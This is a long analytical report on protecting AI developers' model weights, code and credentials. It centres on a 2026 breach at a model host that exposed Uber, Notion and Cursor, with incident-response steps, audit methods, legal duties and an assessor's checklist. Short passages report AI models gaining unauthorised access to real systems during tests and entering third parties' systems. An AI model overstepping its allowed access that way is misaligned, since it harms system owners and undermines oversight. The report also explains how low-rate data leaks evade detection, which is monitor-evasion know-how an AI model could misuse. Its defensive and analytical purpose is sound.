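| Model weights | 2 TB | 393 days |
| Model weights, 100 times smaller | 20 GB | About 4 days |
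| A large store of source code | 5 GB | About 1 day |
| A research team's documents | 50 MB | 14 minutes |
| A three-page description of a training method | 10 KB | Less than a second |
| An API key | 50 bytes | About a thousandth of a second |

Lowering the limit would make little difference. Even at a hundredth of the rate, an intruder could send out the three-page description in about 17 seconds, and no alarm based on volume could distinguish it from ordinary traffic. Checking answers for hidden data also does little to stop small thefts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect a leak of 0.030 bits per token, and at that rate a 50-byte key would fit into about 26 answers of 500 tokens each. But the full 2 terabytes would take nearly 30 years at the same rate, even for a service that sends out 200 gigabytes of text a day.

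Two-person approval also suits weights better, because researchers could not work if every document needed it.

The developer can protect credentials with expiry and network restrictions, as it does with partners' keys. Anthropic requires privileged users of its cloud systems to sign in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks. But a developer cannot revoke a training method once a competitor has learned it, so the main protection for training methods is compartmentalisation.

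## Responding when a partner has been breached

When a partner is breached, it often tells the developer days later, before it knows what the intruders took. The developer still has to decide quickly what to disconnect and which credentials to replace. Customers of Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, faced those decisions in October and November 2026. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

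Three of these companies have published enough to compare their responses: the ride-hailing company Uber, the workplace software company Notion, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in. Cursor is an affiliate of an AI developer because it belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables from jobs that evaluated models. Customers use these settings to store keys and tokens for their programs. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks said at the time it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

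Fireworks revised its description of the breach on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42. It said the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. As of mid-November, it had not said how the intruder first obtained the credentials.

The other intrusion came through a partner, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. That company had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the intruder used it to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it noticed the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed source who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer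 data.

### Whether the intruder took model weights

News reports differ in how they describe the compromised model weights. Инк listed them without qualification. Bloomberg quoted Fireworks' 9 November bulletin as referring to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", and David also describes the weights as incomplete. Bloomberg and David both connect these files to the 6 October intrusion and to a limited set of customers' accounts.

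The intruder therefore probably had access to some weights belonging to customers. Fireworks did not name those customers, and none of the three companies has reported losing a model. An intrusion can also affect a file without the intruder copying it.

Fireworks did not explain what "incomplete" means. The files may be of little use if the intruder copied only part of a finished model, but the loss would be much more serious if the files were checkpoints from late in training. Customers who had models on the platform need to ask Fireworks which files the intruder reached.

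### When each customer found out

The table combines the companies' statements with press accounts of their notices. Notion's dates come from its security notice, which Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) summarises. Cursor's dates come from its blog post *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November.

| | Uber | Notion | Cursor |
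|---|---|---|---|
| Learned of the intrusion | 9 October, from Fireworks | 2 November, from Fireworks | From its own monitoring, on a date it has not published |
| Cut Fireworks' access | 9 October | 3 November | Date not published |
| Learned what the intruder had reached | 13 October | 8 November | Over about two weeks from 29 October |
| Data exposed | Drivers' names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers | Conversations with Notion's AI assistant, from under 1% of workspaces | Records of coding sessions, archived source code, support emails, credentials |
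| Informed the people affected | Notices dated 10 November | From 9 November | From 30 October |

Fireworks discovered the misuse and began to contain it on 6 October. The intruder read Uber's data the next day, and Fireworks told Uber two days later. Uber acted the day it heard, but by then it could only prevent further theft. An immediate warning might have prevented the theft on 7 October.

Uber notified drivers 28 days after it established that the intruder had reached their data. According to Инк, the breach affected almost 150,000 drivers. In *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Gil counts at least 7,870 in the three states with available figures.

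Fireworks first told Notion that the intruder had accessed only synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that customer data might be involved, and two days after that it confirmed the final list. Notion received its first warning 27 days after Fireworks discovered the misused credentials and nine days after the intrusion through the cloud host. It is not clear which intrusion exposed Notion's data. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents.

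### From a shared key to a tampered extension

Cursor had the most complicated incident, because the intruder found credentials in the stolen data and used them to go further. Cursor describes this sequence:

1. The intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It opened a storage area that Cursor used to share data with the company.
2. The intruder copied records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. A small number contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
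3. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the intruder reached archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, the intruder used a credential from Cursor's internal data to place tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the servers that supply extensions to Cursor's users.

The key was read-only, so the intruder could not use it to change the shared files, but could still read a password in one of them and use it elsewhere. Cursor says fewer than 0.01 per cent of its customers had API credentials exposed. At a hypothetical company with a million customers, that would be fewer than 100 customers, but an intruder may need only one working credential to continue.

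Cursor served the tampered extension to at most 5,000 users over just more than 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). The extension tried to give the intruder remote access to each computer, but one important step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

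The malicious code also sent the intruder the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys, but not their values, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The intruder could have used the names to decide which computers to attack first.

Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, reported finding it on Open VSX, a public marketplace that several code editors use. Cursor says that Open VSX never had the tampered version and that the intruder put it directly on Cursor's servers. Cursor is better placed to know what happened on those servers. Because Cursor's marketplace gets extensions from Open VSX, researchers could have mistaken a file from Cursor for one from Open VSX. If Phorion is right, though, users of other editors may also have installed the tampered version.

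Anthropic had not published the tampered copies, and Cursor found no vulnerability in Anthropic's product. But an intruder used Anthropic's name to reach programmers' computers through two other companies, a distributor of Anthropic's extension and one of that distributor's suppliers. A frontier developer should therefore have a way to warn users about false copies of its software, even when its own systems are secure.

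### What to do after the first warning

A developer that learns of a partner's breach can follow seven steps. Several can run at the same time.

1. Cut the connection.
2. Revoke every credential that the partner held or could have seen.
3. Keep the evidence.
4. Search the developer's own systems for intruders.
5. Assume that the intruder knows every secret stored with the partner.
6. Notify the people and companies affected.
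7. Set conditions for reconnecting.

Cutting the connection means cancelling the partner's access to the developer's systems as well as no longer sending it data. If Cursor had only moved its work away from Fireworks, the intruder could still have used the key to copy files from Cursor's storage. Uber cut its data connections on the day of the warning. Notion heard on the evening of 2 November and disconnected the next morning, according to UA.News. It still believed then that the intruder had seen only test data, and learned that this might be wrong four days after the first warning. Cursor cancelled the key after its monitoring detected the intruder, but outsiders cannot judge whether it acted early without knowing the date.

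The credentials to revoke include keys the developer issued to the partner, keys it stored on the partner's systems, and keys inside the data it sent. Keys inside the data are easy to overlook because nobody meant to share them. Cursor eventually replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the most dangerous, but at least one still worked when the intruder planted the extension. On 11 November, Notion revoked its own API keys that it found in the exposed conversations. The next day, it warned other companies whose keys appeared there, according to Thomas's *Notion AI*. Public accounts of Uber's response do not mention replacing any other credentials.

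Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives evidence of how quickly thieves use stolen keys. The security company Wiz traced two cases from similar breaches that autumn. In both, someone tested the keys within about 30 minutes. In one case, heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. In the other, it began after seven days, with about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At list prices, the two cases cost more than $100,000.

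Revoking those keys within three days would have prevented most of that cost. Notion revoked them nine days after the first warning and three days after the final list. If it still had copies of the conversations it had sent to Fireworks, it could perhaps have started sooner by searching them.

Deleting data from a breached partner's systems can destroy evidence. On 3 November, Notion deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks, five days before Fireworks confirmed which data the intruder had reached. The deletion may have prevented further theft, but it could also have removed the easiest way to check that finding. It is safer to cut access first, then have the partner make a sealed copy for investigators, and only then delete the working data. Fireworks and Cursor both brought in outside investigators. Little is public about what evidence Uber kept.

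A developer searching its own systems has to treat the partner's normal activity as suspicious. The intruder used valid Fireworks credentials to read Uber's data, and David reports that Uber's alerts never fired. Uber took four days to establish that the intruder had reached its data. Cursor searched for further access and shut off any it found. It last saw the intruder on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt. Notion said that nobody had breached its own systems, and began another internal investigation when Fireworks changed its account of the breach on 6 November. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder obtained the credentials, so customers should also search records from before 6 October.

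A partner's early statement that it has no evidence of access is a poor reason to leave a password unchanged. Fireworks said this about datasets and models in October, then revised its statement a month later. After a warning from Wiz, Northflank, another hosting company attacked that autumn, told customers to assume that the intruder had all their stored settings and to replace every credential in them. Cursor replaced all the credentials in use across its own systems, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. Notion advised affected customers to change any password or key they had typed into the assistant during the incident.

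Notices are most useful when recipients can act on them. On 30 October, Cursor published instructions for checking a computer and removing the tampered extension, and warned that uninstalling it might not be enough. It sent administrators lists of the exact keys to replace and asked the companies that issued the keys to revoke them. Notion let the owners of affected workspaces see which conversations the intruder had obtained. It contacted them only one day after receiving the final list, but a week after the first warning.

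A developer should expect to correct its first public notice. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) at first listed only API users as affected, and OpenAI added some ChatGPT users more than three weeks later. OpenAI said it had notified all of them at the start, so only the public notice was wrong.

None of the three Fireworks customers has published conditions for reconnecting. Notion stopped using Fireworks to run models, and Cursor moved all its model traffic elsewhere. A developer that wants to return to a breached partner should first require an explanation of how the intruder got in, confirmation from an outside investigator that the route is closed, and new credentials with narrower permissions. The conditions should also cover the partner's suppliers. A customer that had reconnected a week after the 6 October discovery because Fireworks had replaced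 its credentials would have been exposed again on 24 October, when the intruder came in through the cloud host.

### Cutting a partner off or keeping the service running

A developer can easily drop a partner that its products don't depend on. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and later stopped using it, and its models did not need usage statistics to answer customers. Losing a host or a data contractor can stop work, which may be why OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated, although Meta paused its own.

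As a precaution, Cursor temporarily disabled internal and customer-facing services "well beyond what the evidence required", and some of its features stopped working. Fireworks later said it had found no effect on its live model service, so in hindsight customers could have kept sending it requests for a while. But they could not have known that at the time, and Fireworks had already revised other early findings.

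A developer can often avoid the choice by treating stored data and live requests separately. In an example with invented numbers, a host reports a possible intrusion. Moving customers to another host takes six hours, and each hour without service costs $50,000. A theft through the partner would cost $10 million.

| Choice | Cost of lost service | Expected loss from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
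| Disconnect everything at once | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Leave everything connected for six hours | $0 | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cut access to stored data at once, and keep live requests going for six hours | $0 | 0.2% × $10 million = $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Disconnect everything, with a spare host ready to take over in 15 minutes | $12,500 | $0 | $12,500 |

A developer with a spare host should disconnect the breached partner completely. If it has no spare, its best option is to cancel the partner's access to stored data immediately and move live requests elsewhere as fast as it can. A spare host costs money all year and may hold another copy of the model, so the developer has to weigh these drawbacks against how often it expects to need the spare.

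The answer is different if the host has the weights of an unreleased model. If their theft would cost the developer $500 million, even a 0.2 per cent chance of theft is an expected loss of $1 million, so the developer should accept the six-hour interruption. It would have to withhold the key that decrypts the stored copies and have the host shut down the servers that have already loaded them, because disconnecting its own network would leave the weights on the host's machines. It should test beforehand that it can do both.

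### Terms to agree before a breach

Customers need a contract, agreed before any incident, that entitles them to quick warnings and to the partner's records, because a partner dealing with a breach has little time to negotiate. The terms below are suggestions based on what went wrong in the Fireworks case.

| Subject | What the contract should require | What happened in October and November |
|---|---|---|
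| Notice | A first warning within hours of a suspected intrusion, to a contact who is always available | Fireworks told Uber three days after discovering the misuse |
| Logs | Records of all access to the developer's data, delivered within a day of a request | Notion waited six days from the first warning for a final list of affected data |
| Deletion | A deadline for deleting each kind of data, with proof, and a sealed copy when there is an investigation | Notion's conversations were in storage although, according to Notion, Fireworks had promised not to keep its data |
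| Suppliers | The same duties for any company that hosts the partner's machines | The intruder reached Fireworks through a cloud company on 24 October |
| Suspension | The right to disconnect on suspicion, without a penalty | Notion disconnected before anyone had confirmed that customer data was involved |

A 72-hour deadline for notifying customers would have made little difference to Uber. Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October and warned Uber on 9 October, roughly within that limit, but the intruder had read the drivers' data on 7 October. Even a 24-hour deadline might have been too long. The deadline should be counted from when the partner first suspects an intrusion, because waiting for proof that a particular customer is affected can leave that customer little time to respond.

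Partners may object that early warnings are often wrong. The first one Notion received wrongly described the data as synthetic. The contract can make early warnings easier to give by stating that they are provisional and do not admit fault. More of them will then be false alarms. If 40 partners each sent three false alarms a year, and each took two hours to check, the developer would spend 240 hours a year on them, which is a reasonable amount of time for a company with model weights to protect.

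Access to logs matters most when the developer cannot observe the intrusion directly. David describes the target in Uber's case as a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, while Gil describes it as Uber's account with Fireworks. Uber could read the access records immediately if the environment was its own, but would depend on Fireworks to supply them if the target was an account on Fireworks' systems.

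A promise to delete data is only useful if the developer can check it. Fireworks said its live model service does not keep data by default. Notion had also used Fireworks to sort conversations into categories for a feature called Insights, and the exposed conversations came from that work. Notion has not explained why they were still in storage. The sorting jobs may have stored data in a way the live service did not. A contract should therefore list each service separately, and the developer should periodically ask the partner for an inventory of the data it still holds.

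A host with thousands of customers may refuse to give any one of them special terms. A large AI developer has more bargaining power than most, but it may still have to accept the standard contract. It can then limit its exposure by using that host only for models whose weights are already public, and by removing credentials and personal details from whatever it sends.

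## Judging whether a developer's defences are adequate

Defences are adequate if they would probably stop the attackers the developer has decided to plan for, whichever route those attackers take. If criminals cannot break into a developer directly but can take the same data from a labelling contractor, the developer's defences are inadequate. Someone has to check both companies' defences before a breach, because a contractual right to see a partner's logs afterwards is no evidence that those defences work.

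### What each kind of check can show

| Check | What it can establish | Does it reach partners? | Does it reach old systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | What the developer knows about its own defences | Only those its staff think of | Only those in its inventory |
| Certification | That certain controls exist in a defined part of the company | Often not | Only within that part |
| Outside audit | Whether records and settings match the developer's claims | If contracts let the auditor in | If the auditor looks beyond the inventory |
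| Simulated attack | Whether one team could reach a target in the time allowed | Only with each partner's consent | Often, since testers look for neglected machines |
| Government review | How the defences compare with secret knowledge of attackers | If the government's powers or agreements extend to them | If inspectors ask for them |

Self-assessment is cheap, and a company's own staff can examine secrets they would not show an outsider. But if they missed a weakness before, they can easily miss it again. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms, where contractors obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web.

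Another gap at a partner came to light in July, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been working on its security since April but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

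Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of its risk reports. According to thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, could have requested a review of the August report but had not.

Certification adds an outside assessor's approval, usually for a scope that the company has chosen. A common example is SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, which customers often treat as a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The company may leave its suppliers' controls out of both types of report. A developer could therefore have a clean report that doesn't cover the controls of the cloud hosts where its models run.

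Certificates can also be wrong about what they cover. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes scanning tools for payment-card security that failed to detect known flaws. Some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

An outside auditor can compare a developer's claims with its records, but rarely has time to examine everything. Suppose two of a developer's 40 partners have serious weaknesses and the auditor picks ten partners at random. The chance of missing both is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56 per cent. The auditor would do better to rank the partners by which of the developer's systems and data they can reach, and examine all those near the top.

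Auditors also need unpublished material. METR had some when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The review did not cover security against intruders, but it is a good example of an outsider disagreeing with a company's assessment of itself.

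A simulated attack that succeeds proves there is a weakness, but one that fails is weaker evidence that the developer's defences are adequate, because a state can try for much longer. Five testers working for three weeks put in 15 person-weeks. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, puts in about 5,200, or almost 350 times as many. Testers also need a partner's permission to attack its network, so they may never try the route a real intruder would choose.

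Even a short test can find new vulnerabilities. A METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents and found several, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Some weaknesses are easier to find on site. For a report published in April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI visited a large US technology company's data centre with former special forces members. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultants concluded that one kind of attack, costing as little as $20,000, could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Officials and operators also told them about a case in which attackers stole intellectual property from the AI data centre of a top company, which TIME did not name.

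Government reviewers may know about attacks that victims never made public, and a law can give them the power to inspect. Without that power, they depend on the company's cooperation. After Anthropic's July disclosure, US congressman Greg Casar led a written demand for information. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

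### The reported ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that both companies stood at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters report in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Gupta attributes the ratings to security reviews. Neither account names the reviewers or the systems they examined, so it is unclear whether the ratings cover partners.

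Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this was well below what the companies would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, who once ran the National Security Agency's intelligence operations and has also been a deputy national security adviser, thought both companies could do much more.

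Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. In the reply that Gupta relays, it did not dispute the rating. Neither account includes a reply from OpenAI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the Financial Times in November, for an earlier article about espionage, that it took protecting its technology seriously "as a matter of national importance".

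The rating is plausible for Anthropic, because a company whose ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders could hardly be fully at SL3. OpenAI has published less about which attackers it aims to stop, so its rating depends more on the anonymous sources and on Rosen.

A developer that is "just below" a security level can still have a serious gap. It might meet every SL3 requirement except the one on suppliers, and a criminal group could then break in through a single weak supplier.

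The ratings matter more as the models become more useful to spies, who would obviously want a model that could help them read other countries' secrets. Two days before the story appeared, the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it added in a joint statement with other officials that the risk was not immediate or widespread.

### What Anthropic says about state attackers

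In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from its commitments, and said that no frontier developer had reached the standard needed to stop them. Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so its statement about itself is strong evidence. What it says about competitors is weaker evidence because it cannot inspect their networks.

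Anthropic also gave two reasons to expect more attempts. Its models were improving faster than its defences, which attracts more capable attackers. It was also making its models' abilities harder to copy through the public interface, for instance by checking customers more strictly. A competitor that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

The company told investors about further risks before its shares began trading in November. Constantin reports that, in its filing with the US securities regulator, the company said job applicants with false identities had already targeted it and warned that state-backed groups or competitors might pressure employees. *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* (2026), a summary by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, adds that AI agents could leak data or insert malicious code into other systems. It also reports that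 four of Anthropic's models had entered third parties' systems.

Investors can sue over risks omitted from such a filing, so companies have reason to list every serious risk they can think of. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how likely each event is. The statement about false applicants is more informative because it describes something that has happened. An audit that covers only networks would miss false applicants.

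### Lessons from other high-risk industries

Mitch and colleagues examined how the United States enforces security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. They identified four elements that a compliance regime needs, and found that regimes lacking one of them had more gaps in security.

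| Element | Purpose | An example of its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | Gives the overseer authority, staff and expertise | Health-data investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose |
| Security requirements | Set out what companies have to protect, and how | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years |
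| Compliance verification | Checks whether companies meet the requirements | Defence contractors that had vouched for themselves lacked basic controls |
| Enforcement | Makes it costly to ignore the requirements | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress authorised penalties in 2005 |

The evidence on verification is the most relevant to AI developers, which mostly assess their own defences. For years the US health department relied largely on providers' own assessments of how they protected patients' data. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread failures. In 2019, Department of Defense auditors found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication and managed known flaws poorly, although they had attested that they met the rules. Many defence contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

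Security requirements can prescribe specific measures, such as encrypting certain files in a certain way, or set a goal and let the company choose how to reach it. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but a company may complete the list and stop thinking about security. Goals suit companies with unusual systems, provided that an overseer reviews each company's plan. Without that review, a company can decide for itself that it has done enough, which was thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's policy.

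Mitch and colleagues propose four approaches for AI:

- a law that obliges developers of high-risk models to meet government standards, with inspections and government-run simulated attacks
- security conditions for developers that want to sell to the federal government
- a certificate that an industry group awards to members that pass an outside audit
- voluntary cooperation, in which the government shares intelligence and expertise

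They expect the first option to provide the most security and to burden the industry most. The last option would impose no burden but would improve security only in some areas and only at participating companies. They could not establish which existing regime works best because few of the companies covered publish enough about their security.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main security duty | Outside checks |
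|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | The Act is in force; the code is voluntary | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the infrastructure they run on | The code includes outside security reviews and simulated attacks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights | The framework must describe the use of third-party assessors, but the law requires no security audit |
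| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly follows California's approach | Broadly follows California's approach |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee |

The EU code is the most specific about attackers. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta declined. Developers that do not sign must still meet the Act's general duty, but can show that they do so in another way.

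California's law has a narrower reporting duty. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might therefore never have to report the theft. The law's security duty also concerns weights, so a developer could comply while a contractor left the developer's training methods exposed.

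A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Anyone assessing a developer there should check whether current state law includes this requirement before relying on it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. In Mitch and colleagues' terms, the accord has some verification but no enforcement. An auditor appointed under it could be useful, but nobody can take a company to court for giving that auditor too little access.

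Congress could replace much of the state law. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish and follow a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report critical incidents to the government (Anthropic's recommended transparency provisions). A draft federal bill from the company also leaked. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

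### Who should pay for stronger protection

Rosen told the Financial Times that protection against a capable state would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She acknowledged that these measures could slow down developing new models. Researchers who cannot download a new tool or open a colleague's results get less done, and a competitor without such limits may overtake the developer.

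Developers also lack some of the information and support they would need. Rosen argued that they should receive specialised expertise and classified assessments of the threats against them. A company cannot easily prepare for an attack method that only intelligence agencies know about. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that government teams run simulated attacks and that developers get access to government programmes for vetting staff.

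Neuberger thought the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic's recent work supports her view that they could do more. From April 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired old infrastructure. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. None of these measures depended on classified intelligence, so Anthropic could probably have taken them earlier.

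Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences still fell short of the standard it would need against states. The remaining work is slower and more expensive, particularly the hardware changes at SL4 and the work at cloud hosts that Anthropic does not own.

Anthropic also postponed a release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if he was not satisfied with its progress by January. Its competitors were free to release their own models in the meantime.

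The case for legal duties depends largely on who bears the loss from a theft. Suppose that reaching SL4 would cost a developer $200 million and lower the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the upgrade saves it an expected $50 million, so it has no financial reason to upgrade. If the theft would also cost other people $5 billion, for example through attacks that used the stolen model, the total expected saving is $550 million. The upgrade is then worth its cost, but the developer will probably make it only if a law, a customer or a subsidy changes its incentives.

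Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and give an advantage to foreign developers that don't face them. A government can reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models. The advantage to foreign developers is harder to avoid, although lax security also benefits those that can steal a model.

The case is stronger for requiring ordinary measures now, such as closing unused accounts, installing fixes, keeping logs and checking partners, because developers can carry them out without state help. For SL4 and above, a legal duty without government support would probably produce written plans more often than real protection.

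### An assessor's checklist

An assessor could be an auditor, an investor, a large customer or a government inspector. The questions below assume that the developer has agreed to let the assessor see its records and run tests.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the developer know every partner and affiliate with access or data? | An inventory that matches payment records, issued keys and outside sign-ins | The assessor finds a partner that nobody had listed |
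| 2. Can partners reach only what their work requires? | Tests in which the assessor signs in with sample partner accounts and tries to open other systems | A labeller's account opens an unreleased model |
| 3. Are the partners' own systems secure? | Test results from the evaluators, hosts and data contractors with the most valuable access | The developer has only a questionnaire that the partner filled in |
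| 4. Do the protections for weights apply at every cloud host? | Egress limits, access records and staff roles for each host | The figures cover only the developer's own machines |
| 5. How quickly can the developer cut off a breached partner? | A timed drill that includes cancelling every key | Staff cannot find all the keys, or nobody on duty may give the order |
| 6. How long do known flaws stay open? | Release and installation dates for each fix on exposed systems, including the slowest | The developer offers only an average, or leaves edge devices out |
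| 7. Which systems no longer receive fixes? | A list with an owner, an isolation measure and a retirement date for each, compared with a fresh network scan | The scan finds unlisted systems, or exceptions have no end date |
| 8. Does the developer check outside software before it runs? | A harmless test package that the build system holds back | The package installs at once on a machine with credentials |
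| 9. Would staff notice an intruder on an appliance? | A test by outsiders who do not tell the security team when or where | Alerts come only from laptops and ordinary servers |
| 10. Could investigators reconstruct an intrusion that began 393 days ago? | Sign-in records from that date for an appliance the assessor picks | The records are gone, or exist only on the appliance itself |

The assessor should choose the accounts, machines and dates to test, because the developer would pick ones it has prepared. If the developer refuses to provide evidence on a question, the assessor should record the answer as unknown. Redactions such as those in Anthropic's August report may be sensible in a published version, but an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement should be able to read the full text.

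Adding up the answers to get a score would be misleading, because an intruder needs only one route. Nine good answers do not make up for an unreleased model that any contractor can open. The assessor should trace each failure to the asset it exposes and ask which class of attacker could exploit it. A slow update matters little on an isolated canteen website, but on a gateway to the training cluster it would be enough to reject a claim of SL3.

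The required standard also depends on which attackers the developer claims to stop. A developer that claims to stop criminals might pass question 9 if its staff find a test intruder within a few weeks. If it claims to stop states, the testers should have months to work and should include people who know how state-linked groups operate.

Few outsiders will see this evidence. A developer can still publish who examined its defences, when, which partners the examination covered and which class of attacker the testers imitated, without describing any weakness an intruder could use.
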